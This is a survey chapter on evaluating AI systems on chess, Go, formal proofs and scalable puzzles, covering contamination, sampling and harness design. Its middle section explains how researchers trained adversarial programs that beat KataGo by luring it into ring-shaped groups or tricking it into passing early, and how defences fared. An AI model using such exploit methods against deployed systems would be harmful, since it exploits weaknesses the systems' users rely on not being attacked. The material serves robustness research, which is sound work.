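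Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so an author who forgets to write "positive" states something false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers also gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula that is true on paper may be false in Lean.

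Such mistakes can make a problem impossible, which lowers every system's score, or trivial, which raises it. If an author mistypes a condition so that x must be both greater than 5 and less than 3, the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a two-line proof of a theorem that was supposed to be hard.

Evaluators can catch many of these errors automatically by having a prover try to disprove each statement and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. Neither check detects a statement that is true and consistent but easier than the intended one. To find those, someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem line by line, and should start with any problem that a system solved with a surprisingly short proof.

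## Choosing positions and opponents from a space too large to cover

Even with a reliable way to grade moves, an evaluator can grade only a tiny share of the positions in chess or Go. The score therefore depends on how the evaluator chooses the positions and, in full games, the opponents.

### What a perfect score on 1,000 positions establishes

If a system fails on a fraction p of the positions in a large collection, the chance that it passes all of n randomly drawn positions is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a system that passes all 1,000 has a failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that a system fails on fewer than one in a million positions takes about three million positions and no failures.

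The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, which is why a small sample can support conclusions about chess. But 0.3% of the 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions is still about 1.4 × 10^42 possible failures. Most of these wouldn't matter, because no real game would reach them. The percentage itself is more worrying, because a player with a 0.3% chance of failing at each of 40 moves has an 11% chance of failing at least once in a game.

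The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so 1,000 positions from 25 games are weaker evidence than one position from each of 1,000 games.

The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over the collection that the evaluator sampled. If 1% of the positions are of some awkward kind, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on that kind of position. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the chess network Allie chose a legal move in 99.9% of random positions, but in only 96.6% of positions where its king was in check. Evaluators can guard against this by drawing a separate sample for each kind of position that seems risky.

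### What each source of positions over-represents

Human games contain the positions that people play, but they over-represent openings because every game starts from the same position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a network can work out the board from a list of moves. About 23% of the positions in its human test games also appeared in the almost 10 million training games.

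For games of random legal moves, the figure was only 2.3%. These games are unrepresentative in a different way, because they lasted about 330 plies on average, compared with 70 for the human games, so most of their positions come from a stage that few human games reach. Sampling uniformly from all legal positions would be even less representative, because most of them contain several promoted pieces. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that only 0.43% of the positions in a large set of human games had an extra piece of some type, such as a third queen or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

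Puzzles over-represent positions with a single winning move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) calls them "adversarial by construction", because the solution is often a sacrifice or forcing line that goes against the cautious habits a network learns from ordinary play. Puzzle difficulty ratings can also be misleading. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used 1,118 Lichess puzzles, which took one or two moves to solve if rated below 2000 and three to five if rated above. A system that fails on the harder puzzles may be missing difficult ideas or just losing track of longer lines.

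A system's own games include the positions its choices lead to, even those that follow from its mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues point out that when the Leela network plays without search, it makes weaker moves and reaches positions unlike those it learned from. A test on the training games would miss these positions. But a system's own games leave out anything its usual opponents never do, which turned out to be a serious gap in Go.

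### Why a new position can still be familiar

Researchers often check for memorisation by counting how many test positions also appear in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a transformer to play chess without search, took their test games from the month after their training games. Even so, 14.7% of the test positions were in the training data, mostly from early in the game. They kept these positions because removing them would have made the test unlike real play. *Chess-World-Model* instead reported separate scores for positions outside its training data. Accuracy on these positions stayed above 99.9%, so the overlap was not inflating the result.

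Some overlap between training and test data is harder to see. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess program guided by a model of human play, found that one player's moves could be in the training data while the opponent's moves from the same game were in the test. Because the training examples included recent moves, they revealed some of the opponent's moves in the test. The program's gains held up after the researchers removed all test positions from games used in training.

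An exact match is a poor measure of familiarity, though. Moving one pawn at the edge of the board creates a new position in which the best move may be the same, for the same reason. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows how much familiarity can help without any exact overlap. Tang trained a very small language model, with 25 million parameters, only on 13.3 million puzzle positions from Lichess. It solved 81.7% of a set of checkmate puzzles, none of which was in its training data. ChessGPT, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, solved 27.9%.

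Tang also trained the same design on positions from games between versions of Stockfish. This version found the right move 2.2% of the time and made a legal move only 28% of the time. It trained on about 240 times fewer positions, so the comparison can't show whether the kind or the amount of training data caused the difference. Even so, the first result shows that a test can pass an overlap check and still consist of a type of problem that the system has practised millions of times.

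Mészáros and colleagues took a more direct approach and controlled what their network saw in training. They took the same human games that Ruoss and colleagues had used, removed every position with an extra piece of some type or with two bishops on squares of the same colour, and trained a transformer the size of Ruoss and colleagues' largest on the rest. They then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed, and on stranger ones.

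| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreed with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with an extra piece | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

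The network had learned rules that apply beyond its training positions, since it still made legal moves 90% of the time on boards with up to 15 knights. Its few illegal moves on the puzzles all came from moving a pinned piece, which has to stay put to shield the king.

The last column, agreement with Stockfish, is harder to interpret. Many moves in a starting position are about equally good, so a sensible player will often disagree with the engine. The same probably applies to the boards full of knights, where White is so far ahead that dozens of moves may win. Engine agreement is a fair measure only when the sets of positions being compared have similar numbers of good moves. The legal-move column doesn't have this problem.

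General language models lose much more accuracy on unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, can't see what these models trained on, so they estimated how familiar a position was from how it arose. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Common positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
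- Nearby positions come from ten random moves by each side and don't appear in that database.
- Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

With reasoning at its lowest setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of the nearby ones and 51.6% of the random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The comparison between the two models is unreliable because Pleiss and colleagues counted badly formatted answers as illegal moves, and these made up nearly half of Claude's total. Both models date from the winter of 2025–26, and later ones may do better. The useful result is the increase within each model from common to random positions, because the rules are the same in all three sets.

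Pleiss and colleagues are more cautious about the quality of the legal moves, because random positions may be harder. Leela's results support that worry, since Leela should depend much less on having seen a position before, yet its average loss per move still ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, they suggest comparing common positions with rare ones that have the same pieces and the same number of legal moves, and testing people on both.

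### Keeping published puzzles and openings out of the test

Contamination is hard to rule out in chess because the best sources of test material are public. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a 3,500-question benchmark, relies heavily on Lichess's puzzles and its published Stockfish evaluations, which developers can just as easily train on. Openings have been in books and databases for much longer, so a test that includes the first ten moves partly measures recall.

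One remedy is to keep the test private. But if a model runs on its developer's computers, testing it gives the developer every question, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer won't store the questions or train on them.

Another option is to make new positions for each test, as Epoch AI did for its chess puzzles. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* draws its puzzles from public data. It notes that models may have seen them, but that the same program can build a new set from more recent games whenever the old one becomes suspect. Recent games alone aren't enough, as the 14.7% overlap in Ruoss and colleagues' data shows, so the evaluator should also drop the opening moves or check them against a database. A new set should be built the same way as the old one, with the same mix of game stages and difficulty. If a system then scores much lower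 on the new set, contamination is a likely reason. Wen and colleagues keep their difficulty settings fixed and numbered by version so that scores stay comparable as they refresh the questions.

In full games, the evaluator can choose the openings, as Game Arena did in its second chess competition. This also stops programs from repeating themselves. Tang had Stockfish play 1,050 games against weakened versions of itself without setting the openings, and about 9% of the positions recurred between games. Rare openings guard against memorisation better than popular ones, provided neither side starts with a large advantage. Playing each opening twice, with the sides swapped, cancels out a small advantage.

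To fix the problem in Tang's experiment, the evaluator has to vary the kind of position as well as use new ones. The network had seen none of the test positions but had practised millions like them.

### Opponents who don't look for weaknesses

The choice of opponents matters just as much. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated about 600 points higher against people than against programs. Opponents may also fail to punish errors that are quite common. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that two awari programs with a reputation for almost perfect play chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases when researchers graded them against the game's complete solution.

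Rare errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a program goes badly wrong in one position in a million. A random sample of 1,000 positions has a 0.1% chance of including such a position. Ordinary opponents will seldom reach one, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer towards it in every game.

### How an attacker beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played by the normal rules of Go. During training it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

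The attacker started with random weights and learned much like KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

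The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, then passed as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this by preventing KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often predicts a loss only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

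This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

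The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. A single rating for each player can't describe this cycle, because a higher-rated player is always favored over a lower-rated one.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo program on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. The same method beat Leela Zero, another Go program, and other players have since used it against several more. KataGo had been available to the public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

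### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after about 50% more training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each one, because a defence that works only against known attacks is of little use against someone who can look for new ones.

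| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2023 and 2024 versions of KataGo had trained on ring positions for much longer than the version that Wang and colleagues beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also found another weakness in this version. KataGo sometimes gave away two stones in a place where the rules against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. An attacker trained with 6% as much computation as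 KataGo exploited this to win 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations, but the method worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The second defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it safe. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42% of its games even against heavy search. They then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of KataGo's training computation. It won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

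These rounds also show why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Three of the attackers did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

The last defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small overlapping patches, and its developer had suggested that it judges whether a group is safe by a local calculation that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that, with enough search, it played as well as the best humans, but it also lost to attacks that used rings. The cause is therefore more likely to be self-play, where rings seldom arise and neither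 side has learned to exploit them.

### When average strength is enough

Most people who use a Go program want to analyse their own games or practise against a strong opponent, so KataGo's average strength is the right measure for them. They won't meet an opponent who builds rings on purpose, and the attack doesn't make KataGo's advice in ordinary positions any worse. Defending against attacks can also weaken ordinary play. KataGo's developer gave ring positions only a small share of the training games to protect its normal strength, whereas Tseng and colleagues devoted 18% of the games to the attacker and accepted some loss of ordinary strength.

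The worst case matters more when an opponent can choose the situations a system faces and gains when it fails. Wang and colleagues give automated trading as an example. An attacker with a copy of the system can practise until an attack works, then use it repeatedly against the real system. Even without a copy, an attack developed on one system may work on another, as Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero show. The worst case also matters without an opponent if the harm from one failure outweighs the benefit of many successes, as with a self-driving car.

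The choice of positions and opponents also matters when an evaluator wants to make a claim about understanding. KataGo's results justify the claim that it beats the best human players in ordinary games, but not the claim that it understands when a group of stones is safe, since it loses to an attack on ring-shaped groups that a novice can quickly learn to defend against.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should instead be one of the easier settings in which to build a robust system, because the rules are exact, the attacker has few options and the programs are far stronger than people. There is little evidence from other games for either view, so an evaluator who needs to know the worst case has to look for it directly. The evaluator can start with known attacks and skilled human testers, which take few resources.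 If these fail, the evaluator can train an attacker, and should report how much computation the training used and how much search the program was allowed, because both affect whether an attack succeeds.

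## Puzzles whose size can be increased step by step

A program can make many puzzles larger without changing the rules, whereas an evaluator who samples chess positions has little control over how hard they are. With a puzzle, the evaluator starts at a size that every system can solve, raises it one step at a time and records where accuracy falls. A simulator can check every move, and new instances are easy to generate. The main difficulty is working out why a larger puzzle was harder.

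### Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi begins with a stack of n discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest disc, then the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

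In the Tower of Hanoi, a position never has more than three legal moves, because the smallest disc can go to either of the other pegs and at most one other disc can move. The shortest solution alternates between moving the smallest disc, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A player who knows this rule never has to search the 3^n states of a puzzle with n discs. Adding a disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but each move is as easy to find as before.

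### How small errors produce a collapse

If a system gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1).

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
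| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 88% of puzzles with seven discs but only 2% with twelve. A graph of accuracy against number of discs can therefore show a collapse even though the system's skill at each move is unchanged. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth shifts the collapse upward by only a little over three discs.

The independence assumption is a simplification, and the success rate is higher than it predicts if errors cluster in a few attempts. For example, if nine attempts in ten are flawless and the tenth has a 1% error rate per move, the average error rate is still 0.1%, but the system solves the ten-disc puzzle 90% of the time instead of 36%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the success rate calculated under independence as an upper limit because one error can make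 the next more likely, but errors after the first don't matter because the answer is already wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, separated the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle by always using a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi and varying how many of the opening moves the model had to list. They labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and told the model how to work out which disc to move from the move's number in binary. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and for DeepSeek-R1.

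Raju and Netrapalli found that the simple formula for independent errors fits such data badly. They suggest instead that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the earlier text, until they cross a threshold and cause a wrong answer. In one version of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where r measures the noise. If accuracy is 50% at 100 moves, this gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, whereas independent errors would give 71% and 25%. Accumulated noise can therefore produce an even sharper drop than the table suggests.

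### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
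- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long reasoning before the answer, along with OpenAI's o3-mini. It collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A single wrong move made an answer wrong.

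Reasoning gave no advantage on the smallest puzzles and a clear one on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of attempts with eight discs and almost none with nine. On the other puzzles, the models failed at much shorter solutions. Most collapsed on River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping with four pieces per side, which takes 24. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits.

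Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", partly because accuracy didn't improve when they put a solution method in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method determined every move, so models that failed had not carried it out correctly. For Checker Jumping, the method was a backtracking search that tries each possible move in turn. Models still had to do the searching, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether they can follow instructions.

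The Tower of Hanoi results are mostly what accumulating errors would produce. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, a model would solve eight discs about 8% of the time, which would explain a collapse at seven or eight discs. But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. It would give only 73% success with five discs, where Claude was nearly perfect. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with twelve discs but after move 100 with ten, so it seems to have been less reliable per move on the larger puzzle.

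River Crossing is better evidence of a real weakness, because small errors have little room to accumulate in an 11-move answer. A model that gets each move right 94% of the time would still solve about half of these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

### Replies and counter-replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that most of the findings came from the design of the tests. Lawsen wrote the reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which produced most of the text.

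One objection was that longer solutions exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disc solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disc solution 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than twelve discs. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine discs, where solutions fit well within the limit, but argues that the models were cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

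Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end of the solution, so they hadn't simply stopped early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this, since none of the models in its Tower of Hanoi tests reached the 30,000-token limit. The output limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at seven or eight discs. An early first error is also consistent with accumulating errors, since a mistake can occur at any point in the list.

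Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition: with a boat for k people, n pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles in a revised version and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

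Lawsen's other test asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than list the moves themselves. Several models did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably common in training data, so a model may only be recalling one. They are right, but when the method is well known, listing the moves isn't a good test of problem-solving either. It tests how accurately a model carries out a long routine, which is useful in itself.

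Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of words. It collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, and slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. This shows that random word choice didn't cause the collapse, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes, which it repeats on every run.

The disagreement continued into 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in performance, often of more than 50%. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues argue that a model with a genuine method should get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, p^(2^n − 1), undermines this argument, because it gives an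 abrupt drop for a system whose accuracy per move never changes.

### A million moves without an error

If errors on individual moves cause the collapse, then catching them one at a time should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 discs in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no long reasoning, and made a separate request for every move. Each request contained the solution method, the current arrangement of the discs and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting arrangement, both of which went into the next request.

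For each move, the software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model asked only once per move would have almost no chance of completing the million moves without an error. Requiring a two-vote lead reduces errors to about one in a million moves, which gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A three-vote lead reduces them to about one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong about 10% of the time when its answers ran long. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

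The error rate per move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added discs. This fits with each move staying equally easy, and it suggests that Claude's earlier errors on the twelve-disc puzzle came more from writing one long answer than from the puzzle itself. The experiment did not test whether the model could have found the method, since every request included it. The success also belongs to the whole system, because the software stored the position and held the votes.

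### When the same moves go wrong every time

Voting corrects errors only if they vary from run to run. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on a sample of 10,000 Tower of Hanoi moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a different pattern in Checker Jumping when they gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost free of errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

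With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of the puzzles with 13 pieces per side, all of those with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. A test that stopped at 13, where performance dropped steeply, would have missed its success at 14 and 16. The hard moves also differed between models, so their difficulty doesn't seem to be a property of the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 predict eight moves at a time wherever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, it solved all the puzzles with 15 and 16 pieces and 80% of those with 17.

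GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, so newer models may well solve larger puzzles. Evaluators can learn more from the uneven results than from the sizes the model reached, because accuracy at one size can be a poor guide to accuracy at the next, even when the model has the right strategy.

### Puzzles in which search is the difficulty

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse to marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The player has to look ahead, because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified Sokoban puzzles designed to test planning without making models keep track of a complicated board. Reasoning models got consistently worse once a solution took more than 25 moves, and access to planning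 software helped only modestly.

The number of moves is only a rough measure of difficulty, even in Sokoban. Pushing one box 30 squares down a corridor takes no planning, while a 15-move puzzle may be hard if the player first has to push a box away from its target. A threshold of 25 moves therefore means little without some measure of how many wrong paths each puzzle has.

In other puzzles, a larger instance can be no harder. Suppose the task is to measure exactly four litres using a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. The two jugs can hold 24 combinations of whole litres, and the puzzle can be solved in six steps by filling, emptying and pouring. With jugs of 300 and 500 litres and a target of 400, there are 150,801 combinations, but the same six steps work. Similarly, a Rubik's Cube scrambled with 100 random turns is still at most 20 turns from the solution, because every position is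 within that distance.

Constraint problems show why size is a poor guide to difficulty. A 3-SAT problem asks for a true or false value for each variable so that every clause holds. A clause might require that A is true, B is false or C is true. When there are few clauses per variable, there are many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When there are very many, a solver usually runs into a contradiction quickly. Random problems are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where they change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable. A problem with 100 variables and 426 clauses can therefore be much harder than one with 1,000 variables and 2,000 clauses.

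The number of empty squares in a Sudoku grid is also an unreliable guide to how much search it requires. A grid with many empty squares may be solvable by simple elimination, while a fuller one may require guessing and backtracking. An evaluator can estimate the search required by running a simple solver on each instance and counting the positions it examines. The count depends on the solver, but it is still a better guide than the number of empty squares.

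### Rules for building such a test

An evaluator should confirm that every instance has a solution before testing any model. A solver can do this for small puzzles. For larger ones, the generator can work backwards from the solved position, which guarantees a solution. The software that checks the answers needs testing too. Utsho and colleagues state that a piece in Checker Jumping may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but their published checking procedure rejects a jump only if the middle square is empty, so it would accept an illegal jump over a piece of the same colour. The instructions should also match the scoring. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the shortest solution in Blocks World but accepted any correct one, and Lawsen points out that finding the shortest is a much harder problem.

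Solution length and the amount of search required should vary separately. Raju and Netrapalli's design varies only length, because the puzzle stays the same while the number of moves to list grows. To vary search, the evaluator can choose instances whose shortest solutions are equally long but for which a simple solver must examine very different numbers of positions.

Scoring single moves as well as whole answers makes a collapse in accuracy much easier to interpret. The evaluator gives the model correct positions from many points in the solution and asks for the next move from each. The product of the success rates for all the moves is the predicted success rate for the whole answer. If the model does much worse than predicted, it probably has trouble with long answers rather than with the moves. The positions should cover every stage of the puzzle, since a few hard moves can account for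 almost all the failures, as they did in Checker Jumping.

The evaluator should also state the output limit and work out in advance the largest solution that fits while leaving room for reasoning. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows twelve discs and leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning. Wrong moves, answers that ran out of room and answers the model ended early despite having room should be counted separately, because a longer limit could fix only the answers that ran out of room.

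## Connecting a language model to the task

Building a harness that lets a language model play chess requires design choices at every step, from how to write the position to how to handle an illegal move. Some of these choices can shift a model's rating by hundreds of points.

### One move, step by step

Saplin, a co-author of the benchmark *LLM CHESS*, published an example of how an early version of its harness handles a single move. The harness tells the model that it is playing Black and offers commands to show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The model first requests the board, which arrives as a grid of chess symbols, and then the list of legal moves. It then sends the move command with "e7e5", which moves the piece on e7 to e5. The harness checks the move, updates the board and passes the turn to the opponent. Simpler harnesses send the position and ask for a move in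 one exchange.

Finding the move in a model's reply takes some care. The first version of Saplin's software accepted only replies that matched a command exactly. This worked with OpenAI's models but not with wordier ones, so Saplin changed the software to search each reply for a command. Otherwise, some models would have lost games because of how they phrased their answers.

### Results from the models of 2025

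*LLM CHESS* (December 2025) tested more than 50 models, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A model lost if it gave three invalid replies at one step or took ten exchanges without moving. A game was a draw after 100 moves by each side.

Models that reason at length before answering won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 of its games. Invalid replies ended 71.9% of the games played by models without long reasoning and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. The researchers then matched the best models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 at its low reasoning setting earned a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average player is rated 611.

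In the other main experiment in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), 13 models of similar age played each other in more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates people rated about 1100. Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on Lichess, higher than the people it imitates, probably because playing the most common human move avoids many of the mistakes that individual players make. On ChessArena's own scale, Maia-1100 was rated 2220, o3 1948 and a random player 1524.

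Some newer models have overtaken Maia-1100. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* put GPT-6 Astra at 1996 after 61 games, compared with 1628 for Maia-1100. With that lead, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to score about 89% against Maia-1100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was rated higher, at 2243, but from only 13 games. o3 was rated 1334 in the same table, which fits its failure to beat Maia-1100 in ChessArena. Progress has been uneven, though, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was rated only 501 after 55 games at its highest reasoning setting.

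### How the position reaches the model

*LLM CHESS* also tested changes to its harness, one or two at a time, with two small reasoning models at their low settings. The scores below are from games against the random player and count a draw as half a win.

| Harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, with three commands | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
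| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board as a grid of letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, with no way to see the legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| All previous moves in the prompt | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Each score comes from 30 games, so chance alone can commonly shift it by up to nine points. Most of Grok's differences are too small to mean much, but o4-mini's gain from FEN is probably real.

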